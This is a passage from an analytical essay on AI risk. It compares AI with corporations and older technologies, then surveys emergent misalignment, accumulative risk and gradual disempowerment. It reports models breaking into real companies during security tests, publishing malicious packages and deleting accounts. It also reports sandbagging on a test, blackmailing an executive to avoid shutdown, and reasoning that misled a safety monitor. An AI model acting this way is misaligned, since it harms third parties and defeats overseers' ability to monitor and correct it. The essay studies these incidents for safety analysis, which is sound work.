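Copying also remains a clear difference. A developer can start a thousand copies of its best agent in minutes, given enough computers, but no company can do that with its best employee. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that software may spread past fences that can stop people. Copies are less useful than their number suggests, though, because they tend to think alike. Suppose the average idea scores 100 and the best of 100 independent ideas would score 150 on average. If three quarters of the variance in quality is common to all the copies, the best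 of their 100 ideas would average only 125. Copies may also miss one another's mistakes because they share blind spots.

AI teams have some of the problems of ordinary offices. *The UFAI among us* observes that corporations are good at passing information down a hierarchy but bad at passing it up. An AI agent that supervises hundreds of others can't read everything they write, so it relies on summaries, which may leave out an important warning.

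The limit on quality has weakened most where a computer can check the answer. A team of agents can try thousands of designs for a faster program and test each one, so nobody has to recognise a brilliant idea. Exceeding human judgement is harder in business strategy, where results take years to appear and have many causes. A team of agents may still be limited there, as Microsoft would have been at Go in 2010.

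The restraint that companies are most likely to lose is the one their own staff provide. An employee can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and a manager can go to prison. Software has no career or freedom to lose. Developers do train models to refuse harmful instructions, and an automated manager might be stricter than the frightened person it replaced. But thousands of managers running on the same model would probably all refuse or all agree. Governments can still fine the company and prosecute its directors, as long as the directors know enough about what their software is doing to be held responsible.

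The analogy also leaves out the possibility that an AI will pursue a target nobody gave it, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency. An oil company, by contrast, damages the climate by faithfully pursuing a target that anyone can read in its accounts.

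## Do AI systems fail in ways that older technologies did not?

When a brake fails or a boiler bursts, engineers can usually compare the machine with its drawings and find the part that gave way. A frontier model has no drawings to check, because its behaviour comes from training. Researchers have suggested four ways this could make AI fail differently from older machines. A model may learn aims that nobody wrote down, have abilities its developer didn't know about, deceive people without being told to, or behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

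### Aims that nobody wrote down

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant provided insecure computer code without warning the user. When they then asked the model a set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, so the training had apparently taught the model something much broader than how to write insecure code. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

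Anthropic found a similar effect with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a trick instead of doing the task properly. The company trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more prone to this. It then set an exercise that models could complete only by attacking a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Eight ordinary Claude models never attacked it, but the altered version did in 38% of runs.

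Trained animals are the nearest precedent. In the Second World War the Soviet army taught dogs to carry explosives under tanks, using its own tanks for practice. In battle, some dogs reportedly ran towards Soviet tanks because they recognised the diesel fumes. They had learned to seek familiar tanks rather than enemy ones. The law has long dealt with such uncertainty by making owners of dangerous animals pay for any harm the animals cause, even if the owners were careful. But people have thousands of years' experience of what dogs tend to learn, and much less with AI systems. Few would have guessed that training a chatbot on bad code could make it hostile to humanity.

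### Abilities that surprise the developer

In April 2026 Anthropic's security researchers reported that Claude Mythos Preview had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had not trained the new model specifically for this work, and attributed the increase to general improvements in coding and reasoning.

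According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then reached Hugging Face's real systems.

Older technologies have surprised their makers too. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Still, the physicists had been trying to build a powerful bomb, and they could correct their calculations for the next one. Drugs sometimes turn out to have a different kind of effect from the one their makers intended. Pfizer, for example, tested Viagra as a treatment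 for angina before selling it for erectile dysfunction. Of the four candidates, this one is the least new, although developers still can't calculate what their next model will be able to do.

### Deception that nobody asked for

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers looked for "covert actions", such as hiding relevant information or secretly breaking a rule. In one exercise, a model taking a chemistry test came across a document saying that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed. OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, even though nobody had told it to seek deployment. Across 26 kinds of test, o3 took covert actions 13% of the time. After the researchers trained it to reason about a set of rules against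 deception, the rate fell to 0.4%.

The researchers designed the tests to tempt the model, so the 13% is a poor guide to how often o3 deceives ordinary users. The 0.4% may also be misleading, because the retrained model remarked more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to include more of these remarks, and more frequent when they altered it to include fewer.

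Older machines have misled people, but somebody had always arranged it. When o3 failed a chemistry test on purpose, nobody gained anything. That matters for investigators, who rely on motive. An accountant who falsifies the books usually gains something, and the money can lead to the culprit. Many of the precautions employers have long taken against dishonest employees, such as surprise audits, don't depend on knowing why someone lies.

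### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

From 2008 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the EPA, the software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and nobody steers. The software ran the pollution controls fully only when the readings matched a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxides as American law allowed. Volkswagen put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

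Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between test and road emissions by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year before it confessed in September 2015. Investigators could then trace the behaviour to particular people. Engineers had realised that their new engine couldn't meet American emissions limits, so they wrote code to hide the problem. One of them, James Liang, got 40 months in an American prison. The company paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and in 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers.

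Some AI models also behave better when they identify a situation as a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test.

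Part of the old remedy still applies to AI, because developers can monitor a model in real use, much as the West Virginia team did with cars on the road.

The cause is different, however, because nobody at Anthropic wrote an instruction to blackmail people only when the situation seemed real. Independent researchers later found the cheating routine in Volkswagen's software, but a model's parameters contain no readable routine of that kind. A prosecutor would have nobody to charge with creating the behaviour, although a court might still find the developer negligent. Liang's prison sentence gives other engineers a reason not to write cheating software. The threat of similar punishment could make AI developers search harder for bad behaviour, but it couldn't deter anyone from putting it there, because nobody does so deliberately.

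An AI can also do harm because it is wrong about whether it is being tested. In 2026, some Claude models did more damage because they treated the real internet as part of a test. The same mistake would have made a Volkswagen with emissions-cheating software pollute less, because the software cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test.

### The four break-ins

The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed all happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and they didn't specify which machines the models were allowed to attack. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

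Claude Opus 4.7 had made about 1,800 unsuccessful moves in an attack on a fictional company when it found a real one with a nearly identical name. It noted that the website was real and attacked it anyway. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. This was the most aggressive of four similar runs, and the model didn't stop the attack in any of them.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it, all of them probably run by security companies that scan new software. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. Earlier in the run, the model had tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone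 number it needed to register an email account.

An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet, ran experiments and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's systems. It eventually recognised the company as real and stopped.

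The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command to end the exercise didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

### The case for an ordinary accident

When Anthropic had found only the first three of these incidents, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. McKerchar took a similar view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published on the security company Sophos's blog. He had argued that OpenAI's case was mainly about containment and that security practices from the past three decades still decided the outcome, and he drew the same lesson from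 Anthropic's case.

Much of the evidence fits this reading. Someone had left a connection open, a made-up name matched a real website, a timer switched off a target, a stop command failed, and nobody was watching the exercises live. Investigators of industrial accidents often find similar chains of small faults. People can also make honest mistakes about what they are allowed to attack. In 2019 police in Iowa arrested two security testers inside a county courthouse at night. The state's court system had hired their firm, but the county objected that the state had no right to authorise a break-in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

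An Anthropic experiment also supports the accident reading. Researchers replayed the research model's run from the point where its target shut down, but told the model it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. It gave up within four turns every time. A working way to end the task would probably have prevented that break-in.

The break-ins were also rare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered outside systems, or about one in 23,500. Most of those runs may not have had an open connection or an impossible task, so this rate doesn't measure how often a model will attack when it has the chance. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and testing, and found no further cases as serious as the four.

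### The case for misalignment

In September Anthropic revised its judgement and classed the behaviour as misaligned, because the models had explained away evidence and kept pursuing their task even when this could do harm. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed.

To test Mythos 5's reasoning, researchers showed the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, so the model could evidently recognise the signs when it had no task to finish. During the incident, it had clearly identified such evidence as real only three times, about 1% of the time.

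Researchers then replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model continued in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the site was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those replays.

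Anthropic also paused the run and asked the model whether its actions might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged this possibility 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when the researchers told it that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read. This looks like a mild form of deception, though Anthropic calls the effect small. Tools for examining the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that it doubted its own statements. No model tried to hide what it had done in any of the four incidents.

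Opus 4.7 failed in a different way. It correctly identified the company as real, but acted as if the exercise's organisers had arranged for the company to take part. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which the model engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

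When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the research model had decided to stop, allowing up to ten actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. This made the original decision less reassuring than it had seemed in July. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had a roughly even chance of still working after 120 actions, and a 6% chance after 500. If the chances are linked, so that a model that fails to stop once will usually fail again, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

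People explain away warnings too. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA managers had come to treat damage to rubber seals on earlier flights as acceptable. Unlike the seals, Mythos 5 produced something like an argument for its own safety. Anthropic tested a monitor, another AI system designed to spot dangerous behaviour, on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

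Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises that taught models to accept failure when a task was impossible. It released the other version, which did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal range of variation, and which employees found much more usable. Anthropic now thinks this was a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned, though it has found no single root cause. Uber made a similar choice when it disabled an emergency brake that made its car look bad, except that Uber's engineers knew exactly what the brake did.

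### Would other models do the same?

To see how common such behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, 82% of the time. The rates for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%. An automated system was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. The newer models did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, but the main danger is that a model could mistake a real environment for a simulated one.

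Models from other companies also broke into real systems. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the model's unintended internet access to a testing partner's error. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found exposed login details in the other two. Irregular also ran that test, and Sabin links the firm to similar incidents with OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models.

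One contractor's mistakes therefore explain much of the pattern, which favours the view that these were accidents. They don't explain why models from competing developers attacked the real systems they found. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google denies that Gemini was misaligned and points out that the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Google may be right, but Anthropic's research model also stopped, and replays of its run showed that stopping once is weak evidence that a model is aligned.

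A misconfigured test can't explain every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate exercise in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

### Is catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI models sometimes deceive people. They treat this as an important engineering problem that developers should address both while building a system and while it is in use. Developers already test for deception, and can also look for it by examining a model's internals or using other AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so a badly misaligned system should fail early.

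They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that further research could settle the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because everyone knows it could happen.

The break-ins partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. PyPI removed the malicious package quickly, the security filters on Anthropic's released models would have blocked the three incidents it tested them on, and newer models did better in the simulated exercise. Anthropic found no new kind of misalignment, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to escape oversight. But their argument also depends on AI systems being able to fail safely in early trials, and these exercises, which were supposed to be harmless, harmed outside companies. Examining the models' internals produced only weak evidence, and an AI monitor wrongly accepted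 the reasoning it was supposed to check.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that one can "carve out a category of 'speculative risk', then deprioritize that category". It also denies that people can rely on controlling AI systems without aligning them. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years of the paper's writing, and to become capable enough to overturn any present estimate of its limits. If so, researchers might not learn whether the risk was real until it was too late to act.

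Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid 2024 YR4 as an example of a speculative risk. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3%. They did what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend and gathered evidence first, and more observations soon reduced the chance almost to zero. Waiting made sense because astronomers would know years in advance whether the asteroid would hit. If it had been due in a week, a 3% chance would have justified evacuations.

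The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose there is a 5% chance that catastrophic misalignment is a real danger in the next generation of systems, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is 1%, and the expected loss is the same as from a well-understood danger with a 1% chance of causing the same catastrophe. Research is more valuable in the uncertain case, because there is a 95% chance that costly precautions would be unnecessary. But that justifies delaying the precautions only if the research will finish before the systems arrive.

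Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that AI models can learn harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and can explain away evidence while they damage other people's systems. That risk is no longer speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Nobody has shown that a model would do this on a catastrophic scale, or that it would hide a long-term aim of its own until it was strong enough to act. It isn't yet clear whether models' behaviour is getting better or worse. In the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 behaved much worse than earlier Claude models. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, behaved much better than Mythos 5 but still worse than several older models.

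## Can familiar harms add up to a catastrophe?

Societies have survived pollution, mass unemployment, propaganda and fraud. Some researchers argue that harms like these could still end in catastrophe if AI worsened many of them at once, even if no AI system tried to take over.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is an abrupt event that kills everyone or does damage from which humanity can't recover, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to absorb harm and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

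Kasirzadeh's explanation draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. At first, AI systems cause separate local problems. These spread through the links between the economy, politics and the armed forces, and then make one another worse. For example, unemployment may make propaganda more persuasive, and a public divided by propaganda may then fail to agree on help for the unemployed. Each round leaves society less able to correct its problems, so it can collapse from a shock it would once have absorbed.

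This interaction can make a combined failure much more likely. Suppose a crisis hits five institutions in turn, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five fail in one crisis out of 100,000. If each failure doubles the next institution's chance of failing, up to a maximum of 100%, all five fail in about one crisis out of 156.

Two blackouts in New York show, on a small scale, how resilience matters. In July 1977, when the city was close to bankruptcy and many people were out of work, a blackout of about a day led to looting and fires that damaged some 1,600 shops. In August 2003, a larger blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, but New York stayed mostly calm. The 1977 blackout began after dark, which helped looters, but the city's economic troubles probably contributed too.

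Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk with climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. The comparison explains why every company and every user can regard their own contribution as negligible. But carbon dioxide builds up physically, much of it stays in the air for centuries, and scientists can measure it precisely. Nobody has a comparable measure of lost trust or weakened institutions, and trust and institutions can sometimes recover within years. Kasirzadeh also compares accumulative risk with the build-up of nuclear weapons, which countries have partly reversed, cutting the world's stockpile by more than 80% since the mid-1980s.

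### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the mechanism with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life by 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. Democracies and dictatorships both watch people so closely that many censor themselves.

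The economy is in trouble too. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Corporate resistance to taxes has helped prevent an adequate basic income, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. World trade has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to restore order together. AI systems make more mistakes in the chaos, which disrupts hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with problems at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

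Almost every harm in this scenario is old, and each step is easy to imagine. The scenario doesn't show how likely the whole sequence is, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the idea. The last step, from collapse to permanent damage, is the weakest. Past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. That explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. During the pandemic, world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level the following year. A war with nuclear or engineered biological weapons might do permanent damage, but the scenario would then end in something very like a decisive event.

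### The production web

Critch and Russell tell a story that has no attacker. Competing technology companies sell software that studies a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their job. One company develops a version that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do nearly any job faster and more cheaply than people. Life improves in almost every country because goods are cheap, and some of the people who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire.

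Companies that keep human workers can't match their competitors' prices, so nearly all either automate completely or close. Automated firms also prefer to deal with one another because they negotiate faster. Firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight begin to trade with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs no supplies from companies outside it.

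Each firm in the web pursues some mix of profit, size, market share and status, which its software learned to pursue by imitating human executives. Regulators try to audit the firms but find few records that a person can follow. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims are harmful, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them.

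The firms no longer gain anything by pleasing people, so less and less of their activity benefits anyone. They use up farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen in the air, and they damage the climate. At best, people shut the web down and then endure decades of hardship, possibly including famine. At worst, they fight a war against the firms or die out before they can organise one.

Most of the causes in this story are familiar: price competition, shared resources that nobody protects, and a public that depends on the industry harming it. The new element is an economy that needs no human workers or customers. An oil company that killed all its customers would go bankrupt, but a steelmaker could stay in business without people if it sold only to robotic factories and bought its robots from them.

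The web would have to grow enormously before it threatened everyone's survival. Fresh water is already scarce in many places, but burning all the world's known reserves of fossil fuels would use up well under 1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. People would probably see serious damage long before the end. They would also have human-run courts and police for much of the story, so there has to be a reason they don't act in time. Critch and Russell answer that the change is gradual and people can't agree on when, or how far, to slow it down.

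### What happens when institutions stop needing people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't work without people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures have needed people to invent ideas and pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to make them do so.

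Losses in one area can cause losses in another. Owners of automated companies could use their wealth to block laws that protect everyone else. A government that depended on those companies' taxes would have little reason to object, and AI-written media could persuade people that the arrangement was normal. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as each firm or ministry chose AI over human workers because it was cheaper and more capable.

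The need for workers and soldiers has often limited what governments could do. In 1980, strikers at the shipyards in Gdańsk forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union. In 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If the shipyards had been automated, there would have been no workers to strike, and automated troops might not have refused to attack.

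The closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its citizens. Oil gave Equatorial Guinea one of the highest average incomes in Africa, but most of its people stayed poor under a president who had seized power in 1979. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers Norway as a counterexample, because the country invests its oil profits in a national fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway was already an established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, so its voters could decide how to use the money. This suggests that people should secure their share of AI's wealth before governments and companies stop needing them.

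So the cause is old. Rulers and owners who don't need people tend to neglect them. But even a dictator with oil wells needs loyal soldiers and officials, who can desert. No state has yet been able to do without people altogether, but advanced AI might make that possible.

The loss would also have to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people would need to have lost meaningful influence over civilisation, with no realistic way of regaining it. Dependence alone is not enough. City dwellers depend completely on electricity, but they can still change who runs the grid and on what terms.

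### Tests and models from 2026

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for an early form of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study looked for conversations that could give someone false beliefs about reality, replace their own moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. Losing a skill didn't count by itself, because someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost nothing that matters to their values.

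Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, though, 100 million conversations a day would include 100,000 such cases. Some people asked Claude for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". The researchers usually couldn't see what people did after a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for harm.

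Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the people giving ratings may have changed over that period. Users also approved of these conversations more often than average. Their approval supports part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because it suggests that customers' choices won't always protect their independence. But Sharma and colleagues studied individuals, so their results don't show whether humanity is losing control of its institutions.

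Harm of this kind is also hard to regulate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that it may develop through repeated use without any single event that clearly breaks a safety rule. A tester who checks one answer at a time could approve every answer in a conversation that slowly isolates someone from their friends. The paper describes its own scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that this usually happens.

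*Gradual Disempowerment* treats a decline in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, as a warning. But *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it examined, technology that lowered the labour share would raise wages if markets were competitive. Suppose output doubles while the labour share falls from 60% to 40%. For every 100 units of original output, workers' income rises from 60 to 80, while owners' income rises from 40 to 120. Workers are richer, but owners' total income has gone from two-thirds of workers' total income to one and a half times it. The paper warns that this shift could threaten democracy if workers own little of the capital.

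In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), how far labour's share of income falls depends on whether new kinds of work appear for people. The paper also gives a range for how much ownership might move abroad, depending on how much profit foreign owners take home and how much they reinvest. These results follow from chosen assumptions, so the model helps show what disempowerment depends on but can't establish that it is under way.

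### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that in their accounts each change only reinforces the next, while real societies also react against change. People form movements, governments change course, and countries adopt a technology at different speeds. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to go through.

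Jedlička's criticism greatly changes the result in the earlier example of five institutions. If each failure led people to protect the next institution, halving its chance of failing, all five would fail in only about one crisis out of 100 million. Jedlička slightly overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, though. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk allows for temporary recoveries, although the scenario for 2040 contains none.

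American voters are already showing opposition to AI by rejecting data centres. But data centres are easy to oppose because they are large and local. People who vote against one may still use the services it runs and work for a company that is automating their jobs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that governments' focus on the short term might keep them from acting too. Resistance works best early, while people can still strike and governments still need their taxes.

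Resistance would not necessarily make the transition peaceful either. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause severe social conflict before such AI exists, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail. He calls this a "social singularity". If he is right, the danger described in scenarios of gradual decline may be real but come about through social conflict instead.

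### What 272 experts expected by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries how much harm AI might do over five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks from the MIT risk repository. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

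For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable intangible damage, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

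Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons, had the highest chance, at 21.5%. With pragmatic measures, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance. Misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%, and dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, the same as environmental harm. One expert expected data centres and large models to keep consuming energy and straining resources.

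The definition of a catastrophe is very broad, which limits how much these figures support people who worry most about familiar harms. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005, but it did more than $100 billion of damage, enough to meet the financial threshold. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times that threshold. Two risks could therefore both have a 12% chance of catastrophe even if one would mean an expensive storm and the other a deadly epidemic.

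Environmental harm could easily pass the financial threshold. In 2023 the EPA estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. The world's data centres emit roughly 175 million tonnes a year. At that rate, five years of emissions would do more than $160 billion of damage. AI produces only part of these emissions, and most of the damage would occur after 2030, but damage on this scale would not require a disaster.

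The three-point gap between environmental harm and misalignment may not mean much. Even the estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities had a margin of about five points either way, and different groups of experts rated different risks. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%. But one of them required about 800 million deaths for an event to count as a catastrophe, so a person could consistently accept both sets of figures.

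Simply adding the 18 risks together wouldn't work either. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. If the others occurred only alongside the most likely one, the chance would be about 22%, the same as for that risk alone. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability. They also didn't ask whether one harm would make the others more likely, which Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on.

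### Grave but not existential?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to such estimates in general. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how they would happen. The Delphi figures are better evidence of what worries experts than of what will happen.

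Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than an AI takeover. They see some resemblance between these risks and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but note that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers, whereas they are concerned with the present course of capitalism. They consider such risks "unlikely to be existential, but … still extremely serious".

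Their main precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought overcrowded cities, harsh working conditions and great inequality. Societies recovered, but slowly. Britain passed its first effective factory law in 1833, and most working men there could not vote until 1884. Many people lived and died before conditions improved, so a harm can be extremely serious without being existential.

But factories needed workers, and workers could win better conditions by refusing to work. The precedent is reassuring about AI only if people keep some similar power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will, because a growing share of human work will, they think, consist of controlling AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove people from those jobs too. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, inequality and neglect no worse than those of the 1830s could last indefinitely, because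 the people suffering from them would be unable to force a change.

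## Will AI spread slowly enough for existing institutions to adapt?

Governments passed most pollution laws after visible damage. In December 1952 smog killed thousands of people in London, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. In 1969 an oil slick on the Cuyahoga River in Ohio caught fire, and Congress passed the Clean Water Act in 1972. People suffered during the delays, but the air and the river recovered once the pollution fell.

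Making law this way works only if the harm grows slowly and people can repair it. Suppose a government takes six years to respond, a little less than the EU will have needed for its high-risk AI rules. In that time, a harm that grows by 5% a year will become about a third larger, while one that doubles every year will become 64 times as large. If the harm is permanent, six years may be too long however slowly it grows.

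### A speed limit at every step

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the wider economy into four steps. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns it into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the broader spread of use, which may require new laws, new habits and differently organised firms.

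They think something slows each step. Inventors crowd around popular ideas, and for decades most neglected the neural networks that today's AI depends on. Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so a developer may have to learn it one firm at a time.

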